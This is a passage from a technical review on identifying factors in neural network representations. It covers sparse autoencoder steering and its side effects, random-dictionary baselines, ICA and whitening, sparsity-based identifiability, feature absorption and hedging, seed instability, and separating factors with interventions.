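*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) measures the two roles separately. Both scores start from the output tokens that a feature's direction promotes most. The input score is high if the feature is active on text containing those tokens, and the output score is high if steering the feature makes the model produce them. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores steered relatively poorly, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that picking the features most correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it. But a poor choice of features cannot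 fully explain Mueller and colleagues' result, because when they instead chose features by their estimated influence on the final probe, the effects were larger but selectivity was slightly lower.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that better correlational scores would still not determine a feature's causal effect. Ordinary prompts produce activations that vary in some directions and not in others. If we add a term that slopes only in a direction in which the activations never vary to the function that turns activations into the model's output, the output stays the same for every prompt, and so does every correlation, probe weight and significance test. But steering in that direction now has a different effect, which can be of any size and either sign. In their simplest example of a misleading probe, two activations are always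 equal and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first has a slope of 1, but changing the first alone does not change the output.

To measure the gap, they compared two predictions of how a small steering step would change the output, using four models from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B and tasks such as naming a country's capital. One prediction was the slope from regressing the output on a feature's reading, and the other was the gradient, which takes one backward pass per prompt. Among features chosen for their large slopes, the slope typically overstated the step's effect by a factor of 130 to 400, depending on the model. The gradient matched the measured effect almost exactly, as expected, because it is defined as the effect of a very small step.

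Ablation is a harder test because the edit is not small. The gradient predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases, and the regression did so in 17–35%. The regression scored below chance because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and their regression used only the last token, where many of the features are never active. Some of the difference between the two methods therefore comes from restricting the regression to the last token.

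The gradient predicts a feature's effect less accurately as the edit gets larger. For edits the size of a feature's maximum observed activation, the gradient still gave the right direction for nearly every feature. At five times that distance, the actual effect of most features differed from the prediction by more than half. Mueller and colleagues steered at about this strength, so their selectivity scores may not hold for smaller edits. A researcher could check by computing the gradient of every concept's probe, which gives the matrix S for small steps without any steering.

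A feature can also control a concept that it never detects. The clearest case is the earlier two-feature superposition example, h = f_1 − f_2. An SAE feature that equals h when h is positive, and zero otherwise, is active for f_1 but never for f_2 alone. Its direction is opposite to that of f_2, so the two match perfectly under a similarity score that ignores sign. Ablating the SAE feature has no effect on an input that contains only f_2, but setting it to a negative value makes f_2 appear.

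Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found five such cases in small synthetic models. Ablating the matched feature had no effect in any of them, while steering it moved the intended concept 143 to 310 times as much as the average other concept. Bal is an independent researcher working alone, and the reported rates deserve less weight than the mechanism, which anyone can check by hand. The detailed results do not support the abstract's claim that up to 77% of the features passing a similarity threshold of 0.90 never activated for their concept. The 77% is 17 of all 22 matches in a poorly trained SAE, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as passing the threshold. In a rerun with stricter control of randomness, 3 of the 18 features that passed in the poorly trained SAE and 2 of 22 in a well-trained one never activated for their concept. These counts are unstable, since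 only about 2 features had passed in the poorly trained SAE before the rerun. In a public SAE for GPT-2, only 7 of 83 concepts passed a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of the matched features never activated.

### What can cause a side effect

A mixed component is only one possible reason why steering changes an unrelated concept. Later layers may link two concepts that are separate at the edited layer. The probe may respond to the edit even though the model's behaviour does not change. Or the edit may push the activations outside their normal range, where the model's response is weak evidence of how it usually works.

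| Source of the side effect | Control | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed component | Steer along the average difference between paired inputs that differ only in the intended concept | The side effect disappears |
| Later layers | Read all concepts at the edited layer as well as later ones | The side effect appears only in later layers |
| Probe | Score the model's written output, or fit a second probe on different data | The side effect depends on the readout |
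| Edit outside the normal range | Lower the strength to values that occur naturally, and try random directions of the same length | The side effect fades faster than the intended effect, or random directions produce it too |

The first control uses paired inputs that differ only in z_1. Under linear mixing, their components differ by the first column of L, and moving the components in that direction changes z_1 alone. Any side effect that remains must therefore have a cause other than linear mixing.

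Mueller and colleagues checked their probes and found that each was accurate for its own concept and at chance for the others. This rules out a probe that confuses concepts in ordinary sentences, but the argument of Guo and colleagues also applies to probes. A probe is trained on natural activations, and this training does not determine how it responds to a direction in which those activations never vary, so it might respond to a decoder vector that has nothing to do with its concept. Scoring written answers, as Ong and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

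Ong and colleagues also tried random directions, which changed the scores by only about 0.007, so the side effects come from the chosen directions and not from disturbing the model in general. They kept each strength within a range that still produced coherent text, which makes it less likely that out-of-range edits caused the side effects. The controls do not show whether the side effects come from mixed directions or from links in later layers. About 64% of the variation in side effects followed one pattern, from terse answers to longer, more explanatory ones. Behaviours such as explaining and taking initiative may go together once a model starts to elaborate, even if their directions are completely separate. Answer length accounted for at most 19% of the side effects.

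They found that in 18–26% of the pairs with significant effects both ways, the effects had opposite signs. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. No measure of similarity between two directions can predict these opposite signs, because similarity is the same both ways, but linear mixing can produce them. In the 45-degree rotation, for example, raising the first component raises both factors, while raising the second raises z_2 and lowers z_1.

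A test that finds no side effects covers only the concepts on the list, at the strengths tried, so the component could still affect something that nobody measured. Even an edit that works without side effects may not show how the model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with a three-number example, based on a 2024 argument by Aleksandar Makelov and co-workers. Input A has the activations (2, 0, 1) and input B has (0, 0, 0). The output is the sum of the second and third numbers, so it is 1 for A and 0 for B. The first number distinguishes the inputs but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is normally zero, and the third causes the difference in output.

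If we now copy A's value along the direction (1, 1, 0) into B, B becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output becomes 1, the same as A's. The edit appears to succeed completely, even though the third number never changed. It took information from a number that the model ignores and passed it through one that the model does not normally use. Such a direction is enough to control the output, but to find the normal route, a researcher would have to test the three numbers separately.

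### Comparing with random dictionaries

A good score on a causal test should also be compared with the score of a dictionary that has learned little. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built three such baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The first fixes the decoder's directions at random values. The second fixes the encoder's weights at random values, so the inputs that activate each feature are largely random. The third, called soft-frozen, lets each decoder direction move but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

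The causal test measures whether one fact about a city can be changed without changing others. For example, a trained mask selects which feature values to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The aim is for the model to place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. The table gives the results for two types of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs.

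| Dictionary | BatchTopK SAE | JumpReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Random encoder | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random decoder | 0.56 | 0.59 |

An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because it leaves every other fact the same. The random decoder's gain over that baseline is only about a quarter of the trained BatchTopK dictionary's, and the random encoder's is about two thirds. Learning the features therefore helps, and across all models and layers the trained dictionaries were significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons. At a later layer of the same model, every dictionary scored between 0.49 and 0.51. Hardly any edits can have succeeded there, so those scores don't show whether learning the features helps at that layer.

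The soft-frozen result is more troubling, although these directions are not purely random. A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets up to 36% of a direction's squared length be learned. But the score was still 0.68 when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.95, which leaves less than 10% to be learned. They calculate that directions this close to random starting points have almost no chance of lining up with any particular concept. Dictionaries can also reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. On synthetic data with 3,200 known features of widely varying frequency, three of four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

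The mask helps explain why such dictionaries edit facts so well. It can combine any of more than 70,000 features, and a suitable combination can isolate a concept even if every feature in it is mixed, just as weighting both components recovers z_1 in the running example. The editing score therefore measures whether some set of features can change one fact without changing the others. To test a claim about a single feature, a researcher should steer that feature alone and compare its selectivity with that of features chosen the same way from a soft-frozen dictionary.

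## Separating factors by assuming independence or sparsity

If the components are mixed, a researcher with only one fixed dataset cannot work out L without an extra assumption about the factors, because every invertible mixing fits the data equally well. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the factors are independent. Sparse methods assume that only a few factors matter for each prediction task, or that only a few are active in each input. Any of these assumptions can identify the right axes if it is true, but the method still returns a set of axes when the assumption is false, usually without warning.

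### Whitening leaves a rotation free

The covariances of the components give some information about L. In the running example, both components have a variance of 1.25 and their covariance is 1. L has four unknown entries, so these three numbers leave one unknown, the angle of a rotation.

Whitening makes this visible by replacing the components with weighted sums that are uncorrelated and have variance 1. One way to whiten uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds uncorrelated directions in order of their variance. Here those directions are the sum and the difference of the components, each divided by √2, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

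u_1 = (ẑ_1 + ẑ_2) / (1.5√2) = (z_1 + z_2)/√2
u_2 = (ẑ_1 − ẑ_2) / (0.5√2) = (z_1 − z_2)/√2.

Apart from a sign, this is the 45-degree rotation described earlier. Whitening has lowered the correlation between the components from 0.8 to 0, but each component now mixes the factors equally, and MCC has dropped from 0.894 to 0.707. Rotating u_1 and u_2 by any angle gives another uncorrelated pair with variance 1, so the covariances cannot determine the right angle. Another common whitening formula, which multiplies the components by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix, would return z_1 and z_2 exactly, but only because L is symmetric, which nobody could tell from the data.

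Kanavati and colleagues describe the one case in which PCA alone recovers the factors. If L only rotates or reflects the factors, and their variances all differ, the directions of greatest variance are the factors. If the variances are equal, PCA returns arbitrary axes.

### Non-Gaussian factors fix the rotation

ICA finds the missing angle from the shape of the distributions. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the intuition that, by the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to a normal (Gaussian) distribution than the variables themselves. After whitening the components, ICA therefore rotates them until they are as far from normal as possible.

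One measure of distance from normality is excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of a standardised variable minus 3, which is zero for a normal distribution. If both factors have excess kurtosis κ, the combination cos φ · z_1 + sin φ · z_2 has

κ(cos⁴φ + sin⁴φ).

This equals κ when φ is 0 or 90 degrees, where the combination is a single factor, and falls to κ/2 at 45 degrees. Suppose the factors in the running example are uniformly distributed, so that κ = −1.2. The whitened components u_1 and u_2 then have an excess kurtosis of −0.6. Rotating them by 45 degrees brings it to −1.2 and gives

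(u_1 + u_2)/√2 = z_1
(u_1 − u_2)/√2 = z_2.

Regressing y on these components gives the correct coefficients, (2, 0).

If the factors are normal, κ is zero and the measure is zero at every angle. No other measure would help because, as *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) explains, rotating independent normal factors of equal variance leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Kanavati and colleagues compare normal factors to a circle, which looks the same after any rotation, and uniform factors to a square, whose rotation can be measured from the direction of its sides.

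A short proof shows that normal factors are the only exception. It is the two-factor version of one that Hyvärinen and colleagues give for any number of factors with smooth densities. Let x_1 and x_2 be whitened components at an unknown angle φ from the factors, and suppose that x_1 and x_2 are independent. Their joint log-density is then a function of x_1 plus a function of x_2, so differentiating it once by each variable gives zero. The same log-density is also g_1(z_1) + g_2(z_2), the sum of the log-densities of the two factors. Differentiating this form gives

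cos φ · sin φ · [g_1″(z_1) − g_2″(z_2)] = 0

for all values of z_1 and z_2. One possibility is that φ is a multiple of 90 degrees, which at most swaps the factors or flips their signs. The other is that g_1″ and g_2″ are equal whatever values the two factors take, which means that both are the same constant. Only a normal density has a log-density with a constant second derivative. A single normal factor therefore does no harm, but two or more cannot be separated from one another.

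ICA cannot recover the factors' order, sign or original scale. Researchers must still identify which factor each component represents and whether its sign is flipped, for example by using a few labelled inputs. Because the original scale is unknown, effects are expressed in standard deviations.

### When the factors are dependent

Correlated factors break ICA. Suppose a model has already separated two factors that have a correlation of 0.8. ICA must return uncorrelated components, so it has to mix them. The uncorrelated pair closest to the factors is

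1.49z_1 − 0.75z_2
1.49z_2 − 0.75z_1.

In each component, the leak is half the size of the main factor, as in the running example but with the opposite sign. Applying ICA here would have created the entanglement it was meant to remove.

We can partly test the independence assumption, because independence requires more than zero correlation. With uniform factors, the whitened components u_1 and u_2 are uncorrelated, but their squares have a correlation of −0.43. The correct rotation removes this correlation. If the squares of the ICA outputs are still clearly correlated, either the rotation is wrong or no rotation makes the components independent. Uncorrelated squares are weaker evidence for independence, because the components could still be dependent in other ways.

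ICA also needs the mixing to be linear. Hyvärinen and colleagues recall a construction from the 1950s that takes any function of the data as a first "component" and builds a second one that is independent of it. With nonlinear mixing, independence alone therefore rules out almost no function of the data as a possible factor. In time series, nonlinearly mixed factors can be separated, under further conditions, if they are independent of each other at all time lags and each depends on its own past, or if their variances change over time.

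### Applying ICA to trained networks

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues show that two training runs can agree on an intermediate layer up to a rotation, reflection and shift. They also prove that ICA can remove most of this freedom. If the representations from two runs match up to a linear map with an error of at most ε, then after whitening and ICA they match up to the order and sign of their components, with an error of at most Kε + K′ε². The constants K and K′ depend on the variances of the representation and on the measure of non-normality.

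This result shows only that runs agree, and two runs can agree on the same wrong axes. A further theorem shows that the components are the true factors, but it requires the factors to be independent and non-Gaussian, the network to reconstruct its inputs perfectly, and the process that turns factors into data to roughly preserve distances. Sliding a white square across a black image preserves distances exactly, because the image changes at a constant rate. If the square can also grow, the rate depends on its size, and the guarantee is weaker.

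In off-the-shelf models, ICA removed only part of the disagreement between two separately trained copies. The next table gives the remaining error as a fraction of the representation's diameter. Fitting the best rigid map requires access to both models, while ICA processes each model separately.

| Model | Reordering only | After ICA | Best rigid map | Share of the gap that ICA closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
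| Pythia-160M (language) | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 25% |
| Masked autoencoder (images) | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 59% |
| ResNet-18 (images) | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 40% |

A masked autoencoder learns by filling in hidden parts of an image. The language model improved least, so its components would often differ between training runs even after ICA.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues also tested ICA on four image datasets with known factors. They measured modularity, the degree to which each component encodes only one factor. ICA raised the average modularity of plain autoencoders from 0.39 to 0.65, while the best of three specialised methods averaged 0.59. The gain was largest on simple computer-generated shapes, where modularity rose from 0.34 to 0.79. On real photographs of a robot arm, it rose only from 0.42 to 0.44, and all three specialised methods did better. These are best-case scores,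 because the protocol uses the true factors to choose the training settings.

Their last experiment used microscope images of cells in which researchers had switched off a gene. It tested whether a classifier could distinguish these cells from untreated ones on plates not used in training, despite technical differences between plates. The classifier was a set of decision trees, which split on one component at a time and so, unlike a linear probe, benefit from good axes. Averaged over six genes, the chance of ranking a treated image above an untreated one was 0.69 with the original representation, 0.72 after whitening and 0.73 after ICA. It was 0.70 when the whitened components were randomly rotated. The choice of rotation therefore mattered a little, although a better classifier does not show that any one component is a single biological factor.

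### Sparse use across tasks

A second approach uses several prediction tasks that share one representation. In the running example, the task y = 2z_1 requires weights (2, 0) on the factors and (2.667, −1.333) on the mixed components. A second task, y = 2z_2, requires (0, 2) and (−1.333, 2.667). Both representations predict perfectly, but the separated one uses two nonzero weights in total and the mixed one uses four. If each task may use only one component, one component must be a multiple of z_1 and another a multiple of z_2.

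Lachapelle and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Their method solves one optimisation problem inside another:

1. For a given representation, fit the best last layer for each task, using no more components than the number of factors the task truly depends on.
2. Choose the representation that gives the lowest average loss across tasks with these restricted last layers.

With infinitely many tasks and enough variety among them, the resulting representation is disentangled. The main advantage over ICA is that the factors are allowed to be correlated.

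The first conditions, that the factors and the task weights vary in every direction, only ensure that the representation is a linear mixture of the factors. Two more conditions remove the mixing.

The first condition is that, for every factor, the tasks that don't use it must together use all the others. With two factors, some tasks must depend on z_1 alone and some on z_2 alone. If the only task were y = 2z_1, the representation (z_1, 0.5z_1 + z_2) would need just one weight, even though its second component mixes the two factors. With three factors, tasks that use each of the three possible pairs are enough, so no task has to depend on a single factor. Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that when this condition fails, some groups of factors stay mixed while the rest separate.

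The other condition is that the weights of tasks that use the same factors must not repeatedly follow a fixed pattern. Take three equally common tasks, y = z_1, y = z_2 and y = z_1 + z_2. Predicting y from the factors z_1 and z_2 takes one, one and two nonzero weights, respectively. Predicting it from the components z_1 and z_1 + z_2 takes one, two and one. The total is four in both cases, so a method that limits the average number of nonzero weights could return either representation. If the weights in the third task varied, most of the resulting weighted sums of z_1 and z_2 would need two nonzero weights in either representation, so the factors would need fewer on average.

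In practice, nobody knows how many factors each task depends on, and searching over all subsets of components is too slow. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore replace the limit with a penalty on the size of the weights that pushes many of them to zero. They also normalise the representation, because the network could otherwise reduce the penalty just by making its components larger and its weights smaller.

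The sparse method was tested on 3D Shapes, a dataset of computer-generated images, with labels made from random sparse weights on the true factors. It was compared with a penalty that shrinks weights without setting them to zero, followed by ICA. At some penalty strength, the sparse method reached a high MCC in every setting and matched or beat the alternatives. Strong correlations between the factors and noise added to the factors each hurt ICA badly but not the sparse method. Correlation can inflate MCC, but the correlations were the same for all the methods, so they do not explain the difference.

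Two limits matter for real data. First, the tasks in this experiment were built to have the required sparsity, whereas a hospital's outcomes, for example, might all depend on the same few factors. Second, the result depends on the strength of the penalty, which cannot be chosen by predictive accuracy on held-out data because accuracy gives little indication of mixing. Lachapelle and colleagues also tested a version of the method on miniImageNet, a benchmark of photographs, and found that it could leave about 30% of the components unused without losing accuracy. Nobody knows the true factors of those photographs, so this does not show that the components were separate.

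### Sparse activity and dictionary learning

The third approach assumes that only a few factors are active in each input. For instance, most texts do not mention the Golden Gate Bridge. If the two factors in the running example are rarely active together, most inputs with an active factor lie near one of two lines through the origin. Inputs with only z_1 active lie along (1, 0.5), and those with only z_2 active lie along (0.5, 1). These directions are the columns of L, and a method that describes each input with as few directions as possible will find them.

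Dictionary learning does this with a matrix D whose columns are candidate directions, and it can have more columns than the layer has dimensions. SAEs are a fast version. Lamsiyah and colleagues give their common objective, which is to minimise the average of

‖h − b − Df‖² + λΩ(f),

where h, f and b are again the activations, feature values and constant, and Ω is a penalty on active features. Top-K SAEs need no penalty. Classical dictionary learning searches for the best f separately for each input, whereas an SAE computes it in one pass through its encoder.

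### When the sparse solution is unique

Suppose first that D is known. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical condition for a unique solution in terms of the spark, the smallest number of columns of D that are linearly dependent. If at most k features are active and

spark(D) > 2k,

each input has only one possible set of feature values. The reason is short. If f and f′ both reproduce the same input, then D(f − f′) = 0. The difference f − f′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, and any 2k columns are independent, so the difference must be zero.

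For example, the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have a spark of 3, so one active feature is always identifiable but two are not. The input (2, 1) equals twice the first direction plus the second, but also the first plus the third. Two encoders could therefore use the same dictionary and reconstruct this input perfectly, with the second feature active in one and inactive in the other.

Computing the spark of a large dictionary is too slow to be practical, so researchers use substitutes such as coherence, μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two features. The solution is unique if k is below (1 + 1/μ)/2. For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, coherence is at least 0.035, so this guarantee covers at most 14 active features, and SAEs of that size often use several dozen. The solution may still be unique for the inputs that actually occur, but proving that would require a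 different argument.

Zhou and Klindt connect the spark condition to classifiers. In what they call the discriminative setting, the factors z determine the labels only through a smaller number of measurements, A\*z. Their theorem assumes that at most k factors are active at once, that A\* has a spark above 2k, and that the network has at least as many components as there are independent measurements. The part of the optimal representation that affects the prediction is then Az, where A has the same null space as A\* and therefore the same spark. The active factors can then in principle be recovered even if there are more factors than components. Invertible mixing of the components doesn't affect this result, because it doesn't change which sets of columns are linearly dependent.

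The experiments tested two tasks separately. The first was to check whether the information about the factors is present, and a sparse decoder trained with the true factors as labels recovered them almost perfectly at every level of sparsity tested. The second was to find the directions by dictionary learning without labels, which is closer to what an SAE has to do. On this task, MCC was about 0.86 with one active factor per input and declined markedly as more became active.

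Other theorems about SAEs also rely on strong sparsity. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery in the limit where almost every input has at most one active feature, and a unique solution if the SAE also has exactly as many features as there are factors. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows several active features and an unknown total number, but requires nearly perpendicular directions and at least as many data points as features. Even then, setting the wrong limit on active features can greatly reduce recovery. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a simulation with 128 known features in which an SAE recovered 98.4% of them when limited to 20 active features, but 23.4% when limited to 50.

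Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a perfectly stable dictionary does not guarantee stable feature values, as in the example with the input (2, 1). They propose a condition that researchers can measure on a trained SAE. Take the features that are active in either of two randomly chosen inputs, and let D_S be their directions. For any values f of these features,

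(1 − δ)‖f‖² ≤ ‖D_S f‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖f‖².

A small δ means that features active in the data are nearly perpendicular to one another. The two columns of L, scaled to length one, have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so δ = 0.8. A reconstruction error can change the feature values by up to 1/√0.2, or about 2.2, times its own size.

The classical version of this condition covers every possible combination of features, so it is impossible to check. Restricting it to combinations that occur makes it measurable, and Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello report that trained dictionaries approximately satisfy it. Their guarantee also needs low reconstruction error, densely sampled data and enough variety in which features occur together, because two factors that are always active together cannot be separated. They also modify the standard SAE, for instance by allowing negative feature values, and find lower reconstruction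 error and more consistent results between runs.

### Splitting and absorption

The penalty on active features can be lower for a combined feature than for the true factors. Let p and c be perpendicular directions of length one, and let an input be their sum. Two separate features with values of 1 reconstruct it perfectly, and a penalty on absolute values gives them a total of 2. A single feature of length one along p + c also reconstructs it perfectly, with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. An SAE can therefore lower its loss by learning a "red triangle" feature in addition to "red" and "triangle".

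In feature splitting, an SAE spreads one concept over several features. A treatment's effect on the concept is then divided into smaller effects on those features, and measuring any one feature captures only part of the change.

Absorption occurs when one concept implies another. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a feature for cities in the USA that does not activate on New York or Detroit. More specific features activate for those cities instead, and their decoder directions contain both the specific city and the general concept. The general feature's decoder direction is still correct, but its encoder fails to detect the concept in some inputs.

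This can badly bias effect estimates. If a treatment makes people write about New York instead of Chicago, the "US cities" feature falls even though the number of mentions of US cities has not changed. Steering the New York feature also adds the general concept of a US city. The general feature's response to that concept depends on which city the text mentions, so the mixing is nonlinear, and no linear method, including ICA, can undo it.

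### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Feature hedging has a different cause. An SAE with too few features for all the factors can lower its reconstruction error by adding part of a missing factor to the feature for a correlated factor. Chanin and colleagues demonstrate this with a single-feature SAE and data with two perpendicular directions. The first direction is active in 25% of inputs, and the second is active in 20% of those inputs and no others.

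The size of the leak follows from the reconstruction error. Suppose the encoder and decoder share the same direction and there are no constants. The best direction is then the one that captures most of the average squared activation, the leading eigenvector of

[[0.25, 0.05], [0.05, 0.05]].

The diagonal entries are how often each factor is active, and the off-diagonal entry is how often both are active at once. The eigenvector contains 0.24 units of the second factor for every unit of the first. In the SAE Chanin and colleagues trained, this ratio was about a quarter.

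A stronger sparsity penalty did not remove this leak, because the second factor never makes the feature active more often. The penalty did help when the factors were positively correlated but the second could also occur alone. When they were negatively correlated, the leak became negative and the penalty again had no effect. In the correlated cases, an SAE with two features learned the true directions. Hedging mixes the factors linearly, but this mixing can't be inverted without a second component.

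Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 features to trained SAEs and continuing training. If an old feature contained part of a factor that now had its own feature, the old feature's direction should shift as it lost that part. They compared this shift with the shift expected along random directions, and with the shift in an SAE trained equally long without added features. In Gemma-2-2B, hedging fell sharply as the SAE grew from 128 to 65,536 features, but never reached zero. In one case, they added a single feature, which responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links.

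A wider dictionary reduces hedging but worsens absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the input from nested subsets of their features, reduce absorption, but their smallest subsets are narrow and so have more hedging. The two errors change the encoder in opposite directions, so Chanin and colleagues tried weighting the subsets so that the errors would cancel. This worked almost perfectly in a toy model with one general concept and three specific ones. In Gemma-2-2B, it improved several scores but eliminated neither problem.

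### Different features from different seeds

SAEs trained on the same data can differ because of the random seed that sets their initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active varied more across seeds than those trained with a penalty on the absolute values of feature activations.

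In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on a layer of GPT-2 to study which features reappear across runs. Each SAE had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if some feature there had a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The average chance of reappearing was about 75%, but few features were near the average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The difference from Paulo and Belrose's 30% is probably due to the different models and dictionary sizes. The two studies also used different matching rules, but Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly the same result with one-to-one matching.

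The unstable features were active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing stable features did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable ones. But the unstable features of one run together covered much the same subspace as those of another, so they were not just noise. Only the axes within that subspace changed between runs, which is again linear mixing, here confined to part of the representation.

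Someone who wants to study a single SAE feature can therefore retrain the SAE several times and discard features that do not reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these SAEs explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones.

A feature can reappear across runs and still be mixed. The threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of up to 45.6 degrees, so (z_1 + z_2)/√2 would count as a match for z_1. A feature mixed by hedging can also pass a much stricter test, because the blend with 0.24 units of a second factor is the single best solution for that SAE and every successful run should find it.

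### Finding concepts nobody has named

Despite these failures, SAEs can suggest concepts that a researcher had not thought of. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that the negative results mostly concern concepts known in advance. In one evaluation it reviews, classifiers that used SAE features did no better across 113 detection tasks than classifiers that used the model's activations directly. In another, prompting and fine-tuning were better than SAE features at making a model write about a chosen concept. Those methods need someone to name the concept first, whereas an SAE produces a long list of candidate concepts without that input.

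Their main example is a study of what makes news headlines attract readers:

1. Train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines.
2. Select the features that predict engagement.
3. Ask a language model to describe what the headlines that activate each feature have in common.
4. Label the headlines for the described concept, and test whether the label predicts engagement.

This method found more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and human raters considered them more helpful. The last step matters most for causal work because researchers can measure a named concept directly in the text, without using the feature. If the feature was mixed, the description may be wrong and the hypothesis may fail, but the feature's leakage does not enter the final estimate. Researchers should run the last step on headlines they did not use to choose the features, since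 some of several thousand features will predict any outcome by chance. The new labels can also be wrong, and a predictive concept is not necessarily a cause.

Peng, Movva and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs are also getting better at working with known concepts. For now, the argument for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts is stronger than the argument for treating an SAE feature as a measurement of one factor.

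### Matching a method to its assumption

None of the checks below can prove that an assumption is true, but each can show that it is false or doubtful.

| Method | Assumption | Check |
|---|---|---|
| PCA alone | L is a rotation or reflection, and the factors have different variances | See whether the variances of the principal components clearly differ. The components alone cannot show whether L is a rotation. |
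| ICA | Linear mixing of independent factors, at most one of them normal | Test whether the outputs are independent, starting with correlations between their squares. Check that at most one output looks normal. |
| Sparse multi-task learning | Each task uses few factors, and different tasks use different ones | See whether most weights can be zero without loss of accuracy. For each component, check that the tasks that ignore it use all the others. |
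| Dictionary learning and SAEs: unique feature values | Few active factors, with clearly different directions | Measure δ on features that are active in the data. Vary the number of active features and see whether the same features return. |
| SAEs: reproducible features | The data favour one set of axes | Retrain with other seeds and match features at a strict cosine similarity. |
| SAEs: enough features | Every correlated factor has a feature of its own | Add features, continue training and see whether the old directions shift. |
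| SAEs: no absorption | A feature is active whenever its concept is present | Label examples of the concept, including specific cases, and look for those on which the feature is silent. |

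## Separating factors with interventions and paired data

Someone who can change the factors one at a time, or collect data in which they change separately, can separate them even when they are correlated, normally distributed or active in every input. This approach replaces assumptions of independence or sparsity with assumptions about which factors each change affected and whether every factor changed at some point without the others.

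### One change gives one column of L

In the running example, raising z_1 by one unit while z_2 stays the same changes the components by (1, 0.5), the first column of L. Raising z_2 alone by one unit changes them by (0.5, 1), the second column. These two columns form L, and multiplying the components by its inverse recovers the factors. The researcher does not need to know how much each intervention changed its factor. If the first intervention had raised z_1 by two units, the first column would be (2, 1) and the recovered factor would be z_1/2, which has the wrong scale but is not a mixture of z_1 and z_2.

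It can be hard to change z_1 while keeping z_2 the same. Suppose z_1 causes z_2, with z_2 = 0.8z_1 + e, where e is independent noise with a variance of 0.36. Raising z_1 by one unit then also raises z_2 by 0.8, so the components change by (1.4, 1.3). Raising z_2 by one unit still changes them by (0.5, 1). A researcher who uses these two changes as the columns of L recovers z_1 correctly, but recovers the noise e = z_2 − 0.8z_1 instead of z_2. Someone who edits a text can try to hold its other properties fixed, but a biologist who changes the activity of one protein usually cannot stop other proteins from responding.

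### Factors that cause one another

*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) solves this problem for factors with linear causal relations. The method uses one sample without an intervention and one sample for each intervention. The samples can contain different units, such as different cells, so no unit has to be measured both before and after an intervention. The mixing must be linear and the same in every sample, and each intervention must target a single factor, though the researcher doesn't need to know which one.

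Their main theorem requires perfect interventions, which cut a factor off from its causes but still let it vary at random. With one perfect intervention on each factor, the covariances determine the factors and their causal relations, except for the factors' labels and scales.

The proof compares inverse covariance matrices. Write Θ for the inverse covariance of the components. In the example where z_1 causes z_2, the expression ẑᵀΘẑ for the untouched sample is

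z_1² + (z_2 − 0.8z_1)² / 0.36.

Each factor has one squared term, the squared gap between the factor and the value its causes predict, divided by the variance of its noise. An intervention changes only its target's term. If it raises the variance of z_1 from 1 to 4, the first term becomes z_1²/4, which differs from the term in the untouched sample by −0.75z_1². This difference depends on a single weighted sum of the components, which must be proportional to z_1, so it gives the weights 1.333 and −0.667.

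A perfect intervention on z_2 replaces the second square with a multiple of z_2². The difference now involves two weighted sums, because the old square also contained z_1. In this sample z_2 no longer depends on z_1, so z_2 is, up to scale, the only weighted sum of the components that is uncorrelated with z_1. The researcher can use this to isolate z_2.

With more factors, the algorithm has four steps.

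1. Compute Θ for every sample and subtract the Θ of the untouched sample.
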